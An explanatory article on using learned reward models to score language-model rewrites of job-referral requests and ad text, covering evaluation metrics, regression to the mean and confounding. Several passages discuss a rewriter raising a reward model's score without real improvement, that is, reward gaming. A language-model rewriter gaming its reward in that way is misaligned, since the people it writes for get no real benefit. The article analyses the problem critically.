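# Judging AI rewrites of people's text with a learned model of success

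## How a model of past success comes to judge a rewritten text

A language model can rewrite a person's text, such as an advertisement, an email subject line or a plea for help finding a job, to make it more effective. Some systems add a second model that scores each version. Engineers train this second model on past texts and records of how well they did, so the score estimates how well a text would do with real readers.

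In this invented example, a software engineer posts on Blind, an anonymous forum used mostly by tech workers. She wants a referral, where an employee puts her name forward at their company. Her draft reads: "Got laid off last week and really struggling. 6 yrs backend, mostly payments. Can anyone refer me anywhere?" A language model rewrites it as: "Backend engineer with six years in payments, laid off last week, looking for a referral. I can send a CV to anyone willing to help. Thank you for reading." The second model scores the draft 0.39 and the rewrite 0.45.

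The result shows only that a model fitted to old requests scores the new wording as slightly more like the requests that drew offers. It does not establish that she would get more offers by posting the new wording, and even if she did, she might not get a job.

### The parts of the system

The *rewriter* is the language model that writes the new version. It can be an ordinary commercial model with a good prompt. In *Building AI Agents to Improve Job Referral Requests to Strangers*, Chu and Huang (2025) have gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, revise requests from Blind to attract as many referrals as it can without inventing facts. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tool that Meta offers advertisers. In the paper's example, a bookshop types "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore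 today." The tool lists variations, and the advertiser picks which ones to run, up to five texts in all.

The data consists of past texts, each with an event that a computer can count, called the *recorded outcome*. On Facebook, the event is a click. On Blind, it is a comment in which another user offers a referral. Chu and Huang find these comments by searching for phrases like "DM me".

The *reward model* learns from this data to give any text a number, its *score*. (The term "reward model" comes from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward.) The last step is to subtract the draft's score from the rewrite's score.

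A model trained on readers' past clicks can predict which of two texts will draw more clicks better than a general chatbot can. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test by engineers at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. They had gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model of the time, guess which of two email subject lines had drawn more clicks. It was right 42.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. OpenAI's smallest GPT-3 model, after training on Nextdoor's own click data, was right 66.85% of the time. Current chat models might do better than gpt-3.5-turbo did, but it still seems that a model needs evidence about a particular group of readers to predict what they will click on.

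### Learning from single texts and from pairs

One way to train a reward model is to show it one text at a time, along with the result. A language model first converts the text into a long list of numbers that reflects its wording and meaning. The reward model takes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until requests that drew an offer tend to score high and the others low. The score, such as the 0.39 or 0.45 above, is then a predicted probability of success.

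The other way uses pairs. Meta had a good supply of them, because advertisers had long tested several handwritten texts for one ad while keeping the picture, the title and the target audience fixed. Jiang and colleagues took such texts two at a time, marked the one with more clicks per view as the winner, and built about 7 million pairs. Their reward model gives each text $a$ a score $r(a)$, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the chance of winning:

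$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(a) - r(b)))}$$

If text $a$ scores 2.4 and text $b$ scores 1.4, the difference is 1, and the model puts the chance that $a$ beats $b$ at $1/(1+\exp(-1))$, or about 73%. With equal scores the chance is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is 95%. The training penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner. Here the penalty is 0.31 if $a$ won and 1.31 if $b$ won. In the second case, training shifts the model's parameters to bring the two scores closer together or reverse them.

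This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 2.4 means nothing on its own. The 73% is the chance that $a$ gets the higher click rate. It doesn't measure how much higher that rate is, or whether either text does well.

Meta and Nextdoor got different results on which method works better. At Meta, a model trained to predict click rates from single texts was worse at ranking similar texts, which is what matters when picking the better version. At Nextdoor, the single-text model won narrowly, with 66.85% against 64.98% for the best pairwise model. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because Nextdoor's single-text model had also learned from comparisons. Zeng and colleagues trained it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a subject line was good, and they took those labels from head-to-head tests between two lines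 for the same post.

Most readers who know the term "reward model" probably know it from chatbots, where the models learn from a different kind of evidence. Developers show paid raters two answers, ask which is better, and fit the same Bradley-Terry formula to the choices. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the result a proxy objective, because using it means assuming that what raters reward in a controlled setting matches what users want later. A lecture on the book's website, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, notes that raters' preferences also drift, depend on how the question is framed, and reduce many qualities to one number.

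Clicks and offers avoid some of this. Thousands of people who see an ad during an ordinary day take the place of one annotator, and Jiang and colleagues argue that the result is both less noisy and closer to what the advertiser cares about. But clicks don't show whether a text is honest or clear, which a developer can ask a rater. Rewriting also produces new versions, which a rater can judge the same day but which have no recorded outcome until someone shows them to readers.

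### How good is the reward model?

Researchers report three kinds of figure, and they answer different questions.

*AUROC* is the chance that the model scores a random success above a random failure. For example, a model might give scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 to three requests that drew an offer, and 0.6 and 0.3 to two that did not. The success has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The best model in the Blind study reaches 0.681.

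*Pairwise accuracy* is how often the model picks the better performer out of two texts. Meta's model managed about 57% on pairs outside its training data. This isn't comparable to the AUROC of 0.681 on Blind, which compares any successful request with any failed one, and these may differ in almost everything. Meta's pairs are variations on a single ad, so the model has less to go on. Some of the labels must also be wrong, because luck partly decides which of two close texts does better. The study admitted texts with as few as 2,000 views. At a click rate near 3%, that is about 60 clicks, and chance alone can easily move that count by eight in either direction.

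Nextdoor's 66.85% needs a different correction. The plain subject line, made from the opening words of the post, won in about 60% of the training examples, and ChatGPT's line won the rest. Always picking the plain line would therefore have scored around 60% on a similar mix. The trained model beats that by about seven points, which is a real gain but much smaller than its lead of about 17 points over 50%.

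*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed success rates. Among requests to which Chu and Huang's model gives a 37% chance, roughly 37% received an offer. Calibration is separate from ranking. About 46% of requests in their data drew an offer, so a model that gave every request 0.46 would be nearly perfectly calibrated but would not rank any request above another. Halving all of a model's probabilities ruins its calibration but leaves its ranking, and therefore its AUROC, unchanged. Calibration would justify reading a rise from 0.39 to 0.45 as six more successes per hundred requests. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that the standard benchmarks for reward models report accuracy but not calibration, so a developer who relies on them can miss poor calibration.

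All three figures describe texts like those in the training data. Chu and Huang tested their model on requests posted later than the ones it had learned from, which is a sensible check that the patterns hold over time. But these were still requests that users had chosen to post on Blind, not outputs of the rewriter under study. The texts in Meta's pairs were all handwritten. Only Nextdoor's pairs included machine-written text, with one subject line in each written by ChatGPT. Every day, the company also compares the model's predictions with new clicks from two groups of users, one of which gets only plain subject lines and the other only ChatGPT's. If accuracy falls by more than 10%, it retrains the model. An AUROC or accuracy figure from old human posts does not show how accurate a model is on machine-written ones.

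### From what the writer wants to the score

The engineer on Blind wants an interview, and comments are only a step toward it. The interview is the *intended outcome*, and two links connect it to the score.

| | Referral request on Blind | Advertisement on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Intended outcome | An interview, and in the end a job | A purchase |
| Recorded outcome | A comment offering a referral | A click |
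| Score | Predicted probability of at least one such comment | A number learned from which texts drew more clicks per view |

People who build these systems usually know that the recorded outcome is a substitute for the one they care about. Jiang and colleagues write that the true goal of an ad is normally a purchase, and that they used clicks because purchases are too rare to measure well. If one click in fifty led to a sale, those 60 clicks would yield about one sale, and one sale each is too few to rank two texts. On Blind, Chu and Huang can see that someone wrote "DM me", but they have no access to what happens afterwards in private messages and inside companies.

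The score can correctly predict the recorded outcome even when that outcome doesn't give the writer what she wants. The engineer's rewritten request might draw more offers, as the reward model predicted, but from people whose companies aren't hiring engineers or who never follow up, so she is no better off. Similarly, a bookshop ad that hints at free books could get plenty of clicks but no sales. The score can also be wrong even when the recorded outcome is a good measure of what the engineer wants. Every offer on Blind might reliably become a referral, but the rewrite might draw no more offers than the draft would have. A request that names one company and one team may score low and attract a single reply, yet still lead to the interview.

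Improving a reward model's click predictions does not make clicks a better measure of success. Training the model on more direct records of success, such as sales or interviews, addresses that problem, but the model could still misjudge a rewrite.

### What people do with the score

Goodhart's law is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version, which Lambert also quotes, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This tendency has several distinct causes, and how strongly it applies here depends on how hard the system optimizes for high scores.

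Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, the more familiar failure in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Testing on fresh data catches overfitting, but it doesn't catch a rewriter that keeps getting better at raising a score that was not quite the right target, because its scores will be high on fresh texts too.

Meta optimizes most strongly for the score, because it trains the rewriter on it. In each round of training, the rewriter produces ad text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the rewriter's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. Errors in the reward model can therefore become regular patterns in the rewriter's text.

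For each post, Nextdoor scores a subject line from ChatGPT and one made from the post's opening words, and sends out whichever scores higher. The same procedure with more candidates is called best-of-n, where the system generates n versions and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change ChatGPT, so the score can only be used to select among texts that ChatGPT would have written anyway.

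The gentlest way to use a model of past success is only to compare versions of a text. Gehrmann writes that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both take a text and return a judgement of its quality, but that Goodhart's law is a reason not to let one replace the other. A score that has shaped the rewriter is no longer an independent check on its work. In the basic version of Chu and Huang's system, the model scores a rewrite only after the rewriter has finished. Nothing pushes the score up, so some rewrites score lower than the drafts they replace. A fuller version also uses scores to pick examples for the rewriter to learn from, which brings back some of the pressure towards higher scores.

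## A worked case: job-referral requests on Blind

In December 2025, Chu and Huang of the University of California, Berkeley, released a preprint on referral requests. They collected 17,542 posts and 27,150 comments from Blind's "Jobs & Referrals" channel, written between late February and mid-November 2024. About 14,000 of the posts (80%) asked for a referral. Chu and Huang scored gpt-5-mini's rewrites but did not post them on Blind, so they observed no offers or referrals for the rewrites.

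### What counts as a success

Chu and Huang found both requests and offers by searching for phrases. A post counts as a request if it contains something like "can anyone refer me". They removed comments such as "Can I also DM for Google?" from the offers, because a post that attracts offers also attracts other job seekers hoping to share them. A request counts as a success if at least one offer remains. 54% of requests failed by this standard, and 31% got no comments at all.

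A referral offer may not lead to a job. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The new $30,000 side hustle* (2025) describes a marketing professional who got five referral offers on Blind, none for companies with roles she particularly wanted. Her request would count as a success in Chu and Huang's data. The article also describes a tech worker who referred more than a thousand strangers to his employer over 18 months, most of whom he found on Blind. The company hired a little over half a dozen of them, so probably fewer than one in a hundred. He had each candidate fill in a form with a short bio, which he pasted into the company's system. With a referrer like him, the wording of the Blind post helps a candidate get the offer but has no effect after that.

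Before training, Chu and Huang replaced certain credentials with placeholders, so that a job title became the word ROLE and a city became LOCATION. They wanted the score to mainly reflect the writing, and to stop the rewriter from improving a request by inventing better credentials. Placeholders can't fully separate the writing from the writer's credentials, since better-qualified people may also write differently. The prompt also lets the rewriter add placeholders, as in "I am a ROLE in LOCATION". A rewrite could therefore score higher for mentioning a location that the draft left out, even though it isn't yet known whether the real location would attract readers or put them off.

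### Predicting an offer from the text

Chu and Huang compared three predictors that turn text into numbers in different ways. The simplest checks for 21 hand-picked patterns, such as a thank-you or a mention of a layoff or salary, and adds a few measures like length and spelling errors. Its AUROC was 0.576. A model that counts words and pairs of neighbouring words, giving more weight to rare ones, reached 0.647. The best was a sentence transformer, a small language model with 82 million parameters that converts a text into 768 numbers. Its makers had trained it on a billion pairs of sentences, and Chu and Huang trained it further on the Blind requests. Its AUROC was 0.681 (confidence interval 0.662 to 0.699).

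Several of the hand-picked patterns come from *How to Ask for a Favor* (Althoff, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2014), which studied 5,728 requests for free pizza on Reddit. Requests there succeeded more often if they expressed gratitude, promised to return the favour or included a photo as evidence. Nine features of this kind predicted success about as well as word counts (0.625 against 0.621). On Blind, the hand-picked patterns score seven points lower than word counts, so the list misses most of the wording that separates successful requests from unsuccessful ones. It is also harder to tell what the best model has learned, because its 768 numbers have no plain meaning.

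Chu and Huang call their accuracy comparable to that of the pizza study, whose best model reached 0.672. But that model also used the age of the community, the time of the month and the asker's history on Reddit. The fair comparison is on text alone, where Chu and Huang reached 0.681 and the pizza study reached 0.625. The pizza study also defined success as receiving a pizza, whereas Chu and Huang defined it as receiving a comment.

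The reward model was trained on the first 80% of requests, up to late September 2024, and tested on the remaining 20%. It correctly predicted whether a request would draw an offer 63% of the time. About 47% of the test requests drew one, so always predicting "no" would have been right about 53% of the time. The ten-point gain is enough to be useful across thousands of requests, but the model is still wrong about more than one in three.

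The transformer is also better calibrated than the hand-picked patterns, though its scores seem slightly high. They average 0.50, while 46% of requests drew an offer. If the excess is the same for every text, it cancels out when a draft's score is subtracted from its rewrite's.

### Four agents

Chu and Huang call the parts of their system agents, and the basic workflow has two. The *improver*, gpt-5-mini, receives the title and body of a request and returns new ones. It is the only agent that writes text. The *evaluator* is the reward model.

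The fuller workflow adds two agents that run before the improver. The *retriever* finds good examples to put in the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The *explainer* rates the request and its parts.

The retriever draws on past requests from the training period that really did get an offer. Chu and Huang first drop the top and bottom 3% of these by score, as outliers, and index the top 10% of the rest. When a new request comes in, the retriever computes its score $p$ and applies a minimum to the examples:

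$$\text{minimum score} = p + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\max} - p)$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the highest score available, and Chu and Huang report a maximum of 0.88. A request that scores 0.40 is 0.48 below that maximum, and an example must close at least half the gap, so it must score at least 0.64. This is a demanding rule, because three quarters of all requests score below 0.59. For a request that scores 0.60, examples must score at least 0.74. If dropping the outliers lowers the maximum to, say, 0.78, the minimum for the first request falls to 0.59.

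Among the examples that pass, the retriever picks the five most similar to the new request by comparing the lists of numbers that the transformer produces. Chu and Huang added this step because the highest-scoring examples may not fit the new request. For example, a request that mentions children and a laid-off husband is of little help to a single man in his twenties. The five examples go into the improver's prompt with an instruction not to copy irrelevant details.

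The explainer rates the whole request "strong", "moderate" or "weak" based on its score. It also rates the title and each sentence using integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to the score. The improver's prompt includes instructions to edit weak requests heavily and strong ones lightly, keep strong sentences and replace weak ones. The examples have the same kinds of ratings.

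Chu and Huang say that not training gpt-5-mini on the score avoids the most severe forms of Goodhart's law. But the score still affects what gpt-5-mini writes, because it determines which examples the improver sees and which sentences it is told to keep. If the reward model overrates a phrase, requests with that phrase are more likely to meet the minimum score and be shown as examples. The improver is then more likely to imitate them, and the evaluator overrates the result for the same reason. Chu and Huang acknowledge that retrieval may amplify the reward model's idiosyncrasies.

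The damage is limited because every example also drew a real offer. A phrase that reliably put readers off would rarely get into the pool, however highly the model scored it, but a phrase that had no effect could easily get in.

### Results

Chu and Huang split the requests at the median score and report the average predicted probability of an offer for each half. The brackets give the share of requests whose score rose.

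| | Weaker half | Stronger half | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.392 | 0.607 | 0.499 |
| Rewrite, basic workflow | 0.426 (64%) | 0.572 (36%) | 0.499 (50%) |
| Rewrite with examples and ratings | 0.447 (71%) | 0.608 (51%) | 0.527 (61%) |
| Rewrite with examples only | 0.446 (70%) | 0.604 (50%) | 0.525 (60%) |

The abstract gives the main result as a 14% increase for weaker requests. That increase is relative, because the average rose from 0.392 to 0.447, or 5.5 percentage points. Across all requests, the rise is 2.8 points.

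In the basic workflow, gpt-5-mini was told to rewrite requests to attract as many referrals as possible. The reward model gave its rewrites the same average score as the originals people had written on Blind, and exactly half of the rewrites scored higher than their originals. The retrieved examples account for nearly all of the overall gain. Removing the explainer's ratings caused only a very small drop, which Chu and Huang report was not statistically significant.

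Chu and Huang do not state which requests they ran through the rewriter. If these included requests used to train the reward model, its scores for those originals could partly reflect memorised results, while its scores for the rewrites could not. The standard error of a share depends on the number of cases, and the reported standard errors fit a sample of between about 2,800 and 2,950 requests. The held-out fifth of the roughly 14,000 requests would be about 2,800. They therefore probably rewrote the held-out requests, which is the sounder choice, though a random sample of the same size would give similar standard errors.

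### Would any rewording do the same?

Chu and Huang interpret the basic result to mean that the language model helps weak requests and harms strong ones. They compare it to a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which found that AI assistance improved the work of less experienced agents and slightly worsened that of more experienced ones. The same may have happened on Blind, but this pattern can also appear when a rewriter isn't especially good at improving weak requests.

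The reason is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme first measurement to be less extreme on the second. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, gives an example from a health plan that had no programme to lower the costs of its chronically ill members. The average cost of the most expensive fifth fell from between 20,000 and 27,000 dollars, depending on the illness, to between 7,000 and 10,000 the next year. The cheapest fifth went from under 300 dollars to several thousand. If the plan had started a programme for its costliest members that year, the programme would have looked like a great success.

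Costs vary by luck from year to year, but a reward model always gives the same text the same score, so on Blind the luck is in the wording. Someone who wrote the same request on two different evenings would choose different words and get two different scores. A request lands in the weaker half partly because of what its writer had to say and partly because of how they happened to word it. A rewrite of it keeps the substance but has new wording, which will usually be less unlucky. Weak requests' scores would therefore rise on average, and strong ones' would fall, even if the rewriter knew nothing about what attracts referrals.

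*Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) also lists mathematical coupling among the problems with this kind of comparison. The change is the new score minus the old score, so the old score appears on both sides of the comparison. Even if the two scores were unrelated, the correlation between the old score and the change would be −0.71.

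Chu and Huang do not test for any of this. The check that follows is not theirs, but it uses the figures they print. Linden gives a formula for the average that regression alone would produce on the second measurement, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. When the groups are split at the median, it comes to

$$\text{expected new average} = \mu \pm 0.80\,\rho\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the scores, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation (a measure of spread), and $\rho$ is the correlation between old and new scores. The sign is minus for the weaker half and plus for the stronger half. Here $\mu$ is 0.499 and $\sigma$ is 0.136. The paper doesn't report $\rho$, but a value of 0.68 gives 0.425 for the weaker half and 0.573 for the stronger half. The observed averages were 0.426 and 0.572.

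That match is weak evidence by itself, because 0.68 is the value that makes the averages fit. But if the new scores have the same average and spread as the old ones, a correlation of 0.68 also implies that 63% of weaker requests and 37% of stronger ones should score higher after rewriting. Chu and Huang observed 64% and 36%. So a rewriter that reshuffled the scores, with no tendency to improve them, would produce almost exactly the basic result.

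Another possible cause is that the rewriter pulls every request towards one style, which gets a middling score. Two papers give good reason to expect some of this. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) took 86 essays that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and compared the writers' own revisions with edits by language models. All the models' edits moved the essays in the same direction and left them less varied. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) had one language model rewrite research abstracts, which weakened the traces of the authors' native languages. The paper calls this effect an upper bound because researchers use such tools selectively in practice. But Chu and Huang ran whole Blind requests through a single model, as the upper bound assumes.

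The spread of scores should shrink if every request moves towards the same middling score, and stay the same if the scores are only reshuffled. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, on the same statistical problem in patients' recovery, recommends comparing the spread before and after for this reason. Chu and Huang don't report the standard deviation of the new scores, but they report the standard error of the average, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of requests. It is 0.003 before and after. Allowing for rounding, the new scores must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.13, against 0.136 for the old ones. Convergence on a middling score therefore explains little of the pattern, though the rewrites may still have become more alike in ways the score doesn't measure.

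The rise for weak requests may still be real. If the reward model is right about wording, a badly worded request does gain from average wording. But a developer could get the same gain by asking for a neutral paraphrase, and strong requests would lose as much as weak ones gained. Linden recommends a randomised control group, which regression to the mean should affect as much as it affects the treated group. Here, the control group could be requests that gpt-5-mini rewords without being told to improve them.

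Comparing the two workflows provides a control of this sort, because both start from the same requests. Adding examples and ratings raised the average by a further 2.1 points for weaker requests and 3.6 points for stronger ones, and regression to the mean can't easily explain a rise in both halves. Regression does change how to interpret the 14%, though. Of the 5.5 points that weaker requests gained, 2.8 is the average rise for all requests, and the other 2.7 is about what regression would add. In the stronger half, regression nearly cancels the average rise, leaving a gain of 0.2 points.

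Chu and Huang explain the stronger half differently. They suggest that the improver mostly imitates its examples, so it can raise a weak request to their level but not beyond it, and that good examples help it identify a strong request and leave it alone. Both ideas are plausible. Counting how many words the improver changed in strong and weak requests, with and without examples, would help to test the second.

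### A cheap screen before a real experiment

The 2.8-point gain is the most robust in the study, but it is also the one the retriever's use of the score could have inflated most, because the same reward model picked the examples and judged the results. Some of the gain may come from wording that works on readers and some from wording that only works on the reward model, and the scores can't separate the two. The rewrites were also new to the reward model. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, the edited essays fell in a region of embedding space (a map on which similar texts lie close together) that contained no earlier human-written essay. If the same happened on Blind, the AUROC of 0.681 is little evidence of how well the reward model judges the rewrites.

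Chu and Huang describe their workflows as proof-of-concept prototypes, a more modest claim than the 14% might suggest. They did not have human readers compare the versions. They warn that the results may not carry over to other platforms, labour markets or periods, and that the advice might stop working if many people on Blind followed it. They argue for the score because it lets a developer evaluate thousands of rewrites without involving job seekers, and keep live experiments for the features that look promising.

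This is a reasonable use, and the study has a good example. The explainer was the most elaborate part of the system, but its ratings added only 0.2 points. A developer who saw that could drop the explainer and run a smaller trial. The result is also fairly trustworthy, because the ratings come from the reward model, which if anything should have biased the test in their favour.

The score is a less reliable check on the retriever because its bias and the result are in the same direction. Chu and Huang could have partly addressed this by also scoring the rewrites with their word-counting model, which was only slightly less accurate than the transformer and was not used to choose examples. A gain on both models would be more convincing than a gain on one, but the models probably share some errors because they learned from the same requests and offers.

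Only real readers can settle whether the rewrites draw more offers, so Chu and Huang propose A/B tests on the platform. They also propose following up with some of the job seekers to find out how many offers turn into referrals, and recording how often people use the rewrites, since many will prefer their own words. The experiment can still measure the effect of using a rewrite if some people refuse. Suppose half of the people who receive a rewrite post it, and offers rise by two percentage points across everyone who received one. If receiving a rewrite makes no difference to those who ignore it, the effect on those who used it is about four points.

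## Predicting success is different from causing it

A reward model estimates how often texts with certain features have succeeded. A writer deciding whether to accept an edit needs to know how likely her text is to succeed if she makes the change. The two numbers can differ greatly even when the reward model is accurate.

Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, give a notation for both. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, it comes to

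$$P(\text{success} \mid T=1) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{success};\ \mathrm{do}(T=1))$$

Here $T=1$ means that a text has some feature, such as a thank-you. The expression on the left is the success rate among texts whose writers chose to include a thank-you. The one on the right is what the success rate would be if someone got every writer to include one.

The two are equal if writers who say thank you and writers who don't are alike in everything else that affects success. Tossing a coin to decide whether each writer says thank you would achieve this, apart from chance differences. But people normally choose their words for reasons, and those reasons often affect success too. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, gives the example of a platform that wants to help users rephrase offensive posts. The platform needs to know whether writing "you" makes readers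 more likely to report a post. Counting how often "you" appears in reported posts isn't enough to show this, because people may write "you" more when they are already in a quarrel.

### A phrase with no effect

Suppose 1,000 people post requests. Half are well qualified and succeed 60% of the time, and the rest succeed 30% of the time. A certain phrase appears in 80% of the well-qualified writers' requests and 20% of the others'. Readers ignore the phrase.

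| | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Well qualified | 240 of 400 succeed (60%) | 60 of 100 succeed (60%) |
| Less qualified | 30 of 100 succeed (30%) | 120 of 400 succeed (30%) |
| Everyone | 270 of 500 succeed (54%) | 180 of 500 succeed (36%) |

A model whose only input is whether the phrase is present will learn to predict a 54% chance of success with it and 36% without it. If the 500 writers who left it out add it, the model's prediction for them rises from 180 successes to 270, but the real number stays at 180.

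Qualification is a *confounder* here, meaning that it affects both the wording and the outcome. If an analyst can observe the confounder, the standard correction is to compare texts within each group and then average the differences:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(60\% - 60\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(30\% - 30\%) = 0$$

The usual measures of a reward model's quality don't reveal the problem. This model is perfectly calibrated, since 54% of requests with the phrase succeed and 36% of those without it do. Its AUROC is 0.59, slightly higher than the 0.576 that Chu and Huang got from their 21 hand-picked patterns on Blind. Testing it on new requests from the same kinds of people would give the same figures. But the 18-point gap is between requests that people wrote with the phrase and requests that people wrote without it, so calibration doesn't show that adding the phrase would raise a given writer's chance of success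 by 18 points.

Confounding can also make a helpful phrase look harmful. Suppose the phrase adds five percentage points to anyone's chance of success, but 80% of the less qualified writers use it and only 20% of the well qualified ones. Requests with the phrase succeed 41% of the time, and requests without it succeed 54% of the time. A rewriter that followed the model's scores would delete the phrase even though it helps.

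### Hiding the credentials

One response is to replace the qualifications in the model's input with placeholders, as Chu and Huang do, so that the score mainly reflects the writing. The example above suggests that this can do the opposite. A model that is given the qualifications can learn to predict 60% for well-qualified writers and 30% for the rest, and the phrase adds nothing to the prediction. Without the qualifications, the phrase becomes the best available sign of them, because 80% of the writers who use it are well qualified, so the model scores texts with the phrase 18 points higher. The qualifications still affect the outcomes the model learns from, because the people who made the offers could see them.

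Placeholders still stop a rewriter from inventing a better job title, but they don't remove differences in style. Experienced engineers may write shorter requests, for example, or use more technical vocabulary. About 85% of the requests also came from accounts with a verified employer, which Blind displays beside the post, but Chu and Huang's reward model receives only the post's title and body. If employees of famous companies attract more offers and tend to write in a particular way, the model will overrate that way of writing.

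A developer could instead train the reward model with the credentials visible and then hold them fixed when comparing a draft with its rewrite. This would remove some or all of the confounding that comes from credentials in the text, depending on how well the model represents them. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) shows that estimating the effect of one feature requires approximating all the other language in the text, and that a poor approximation biases the estimate.

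Pryzant and colleagues describe what an analyst must assume to estimate a feature's effect from old texts. One of their questions is whether customers who complain politely get faster replies. The first assumption is that the text contains everything that could confound the comparison. This is probably false on Blind, where the employer's name appears beside the post. The second is that readers perceive what the writer intended, so a customer who tries to be polite comes across as polite. The third is *overlap*: for any combination of the other features, some texts must be polite and some not. If every polite complaint were also long, the analyst couldn't separate the effect of politeness from the effect of length, even with more data.

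Analysts also have to detect politeness, usually with software that makes mistakes, but these mistakes are a much smaller worry than a confounder. Pryzant and colleagues prove that the mistakes only shrink the estimated effect, provided that the analyst has adjusted for the rest of the text, the software beats chance, and politeness never helps some complaints while hurting others. For example, if 10% of the complaints labelled polite and 10% of those labelled not polite are mislabelled, the estimate will be 80% of the true effect. If the analyst hasn't adjusted for the rest of the text, the bias can be any size.

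### Comparing texts that share everything else

Meta's paired advertisements, which share a picture, a title and a target audience, avoid much of this. Suppose an ad's score is the sum of a part $w$ that comes from its wording and a part $q$ that comes from everything else, including the product and the advertiser's reputation. When two texts $a$ and $b$ belong to the same ad, $q$ cancels:

$$r(a) - r(b) = (w_a + q) - (w_b + q) = w_a - w_b$$

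In the example of the useless phrase, this is like having each person post the request twice, once with the phrase and once without. With or without it, the well-qualified writers would succeed 60% of the time and the others 30%, so the model would learn to give the phrase no weight.

This design still doesn't show which part of the wording made the difference. A bookshop might test "Free coffee this Saturday!" against "Come visit the bookstore today." If the first gets more clicks, the cause could be the coffee, the named day, the exclamation mark or the shorter sentence. Millions of pairs help, because some ads will have the exclamation mark without the free coffee. But if advertisers nearly always use exclamation marks when they offer something free, the model may score exclamation marks too highly, and a rewriter can easily add one to any ad.

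Social scientists have the same problem when they study how a text affects readers. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of political candidates' biographies. Every biography is unique, so to draw a general lesson, a researcher has to reduce each one to something simpler, such as whether the candidate is a lawyer. The paper calls the rule for doing this the *codebook function*. Assigning biographies to readers at random makes the groups of readers comparable, but it doesn't separate features that appear together. For example, the lawyers' biographies may also mention more education or more time in office.

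Egami and colleagues focus on another risk. Researchers often find the codebook function by searching the same texts they use to measure the effect, and with thousands of possible features, some will look effective by luck. To avoid this, Egami and colleagues search for features in one part of the data and measure effects in another. Chu and Huang's split by date similarly protects against chance patterns, but not against confounding, because well-qualified people prefer the same phrases in both parts of the data.

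Meta's design also requires that similar people see both texts. Giving both texts the same target audience doesn't guarantee this if the platform's software chooses who in that audience sees which text. And a wording that does better in one ad may do worse in another. *When do Words Matter?* (2018) therefore tries to estimate how changing a single word affects readers' perceptions of a specific sentence, rather than the average effect across all the sentences where the word could appear.

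### Rewrites that combine features in new ways

Even without confounding, a model that has learned from human writing can misjudge a machine's rewrites. Suppose people who take care over a request write fluently and include useful details, while people in a hurry do neither. Requests with both features succeed 60% of the time, and requests with neither succeed 30% of the time. The training data then contains no fluent requests without details, but a language model can easily produce one by polishing a vague draft without inventing facts.

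Three different reward models would fit the human requests equally well.

| What the model has learned to reward | Fluent and detailed | Neither | Fluent but vague (the rewrite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency only | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Detail only | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Each equally | 60% | 30% | 45% |

All three models have the same AUROC, accuracy and calibration on any set of human requests. Their predictions for the rewrite differ by up to 30 points, and nothing in the data shows which is right. The model a developer gets may depend on technical choices, such as how strongly training penalises large weights.

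This is a failure of overlap, the third assumption in Pryzant and colleagues' list. Some people do write fluent, vague requests, but if the data contains only a few, the score for such a request depends mostly on the model's assumptions about how features combine. Machine editing can produce texts unlike those in the training data, as it did with the essays in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. Adding more human requests to the training data would help only if they included the rare combinations. A developer could instead show rewrites to readers and train the model on the results.

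Rewrites can also help developers find out what a reward model has learned. A developer who suspects that it overrates gratitude could have a language model add a thank-you to many texts and see how far their scores rise. But the language model will probably change other things too, such as fixing a typo or smoothing a sentence. To deal with this, *RATE* (Reber et al., 2024) has a language model change the attribute and then change it back, and compares the two rewrites. Because both texts are rewrites, the accidental changes should roughly cancel. This measures the effect of gratitude on the score, which could be quite different from its effect on readers.

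### Gaming and improvement

Researchers who study exam scores and credit ratings distinguish *gaming*, which raises a score without raising the quality it stands for, from *improvement*, which raises the quality itself. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) defines the difference in causal terms and proves that designing a scoring rule to encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. A developer therefore can't expect to get such a rule just by making the score a better predictor.

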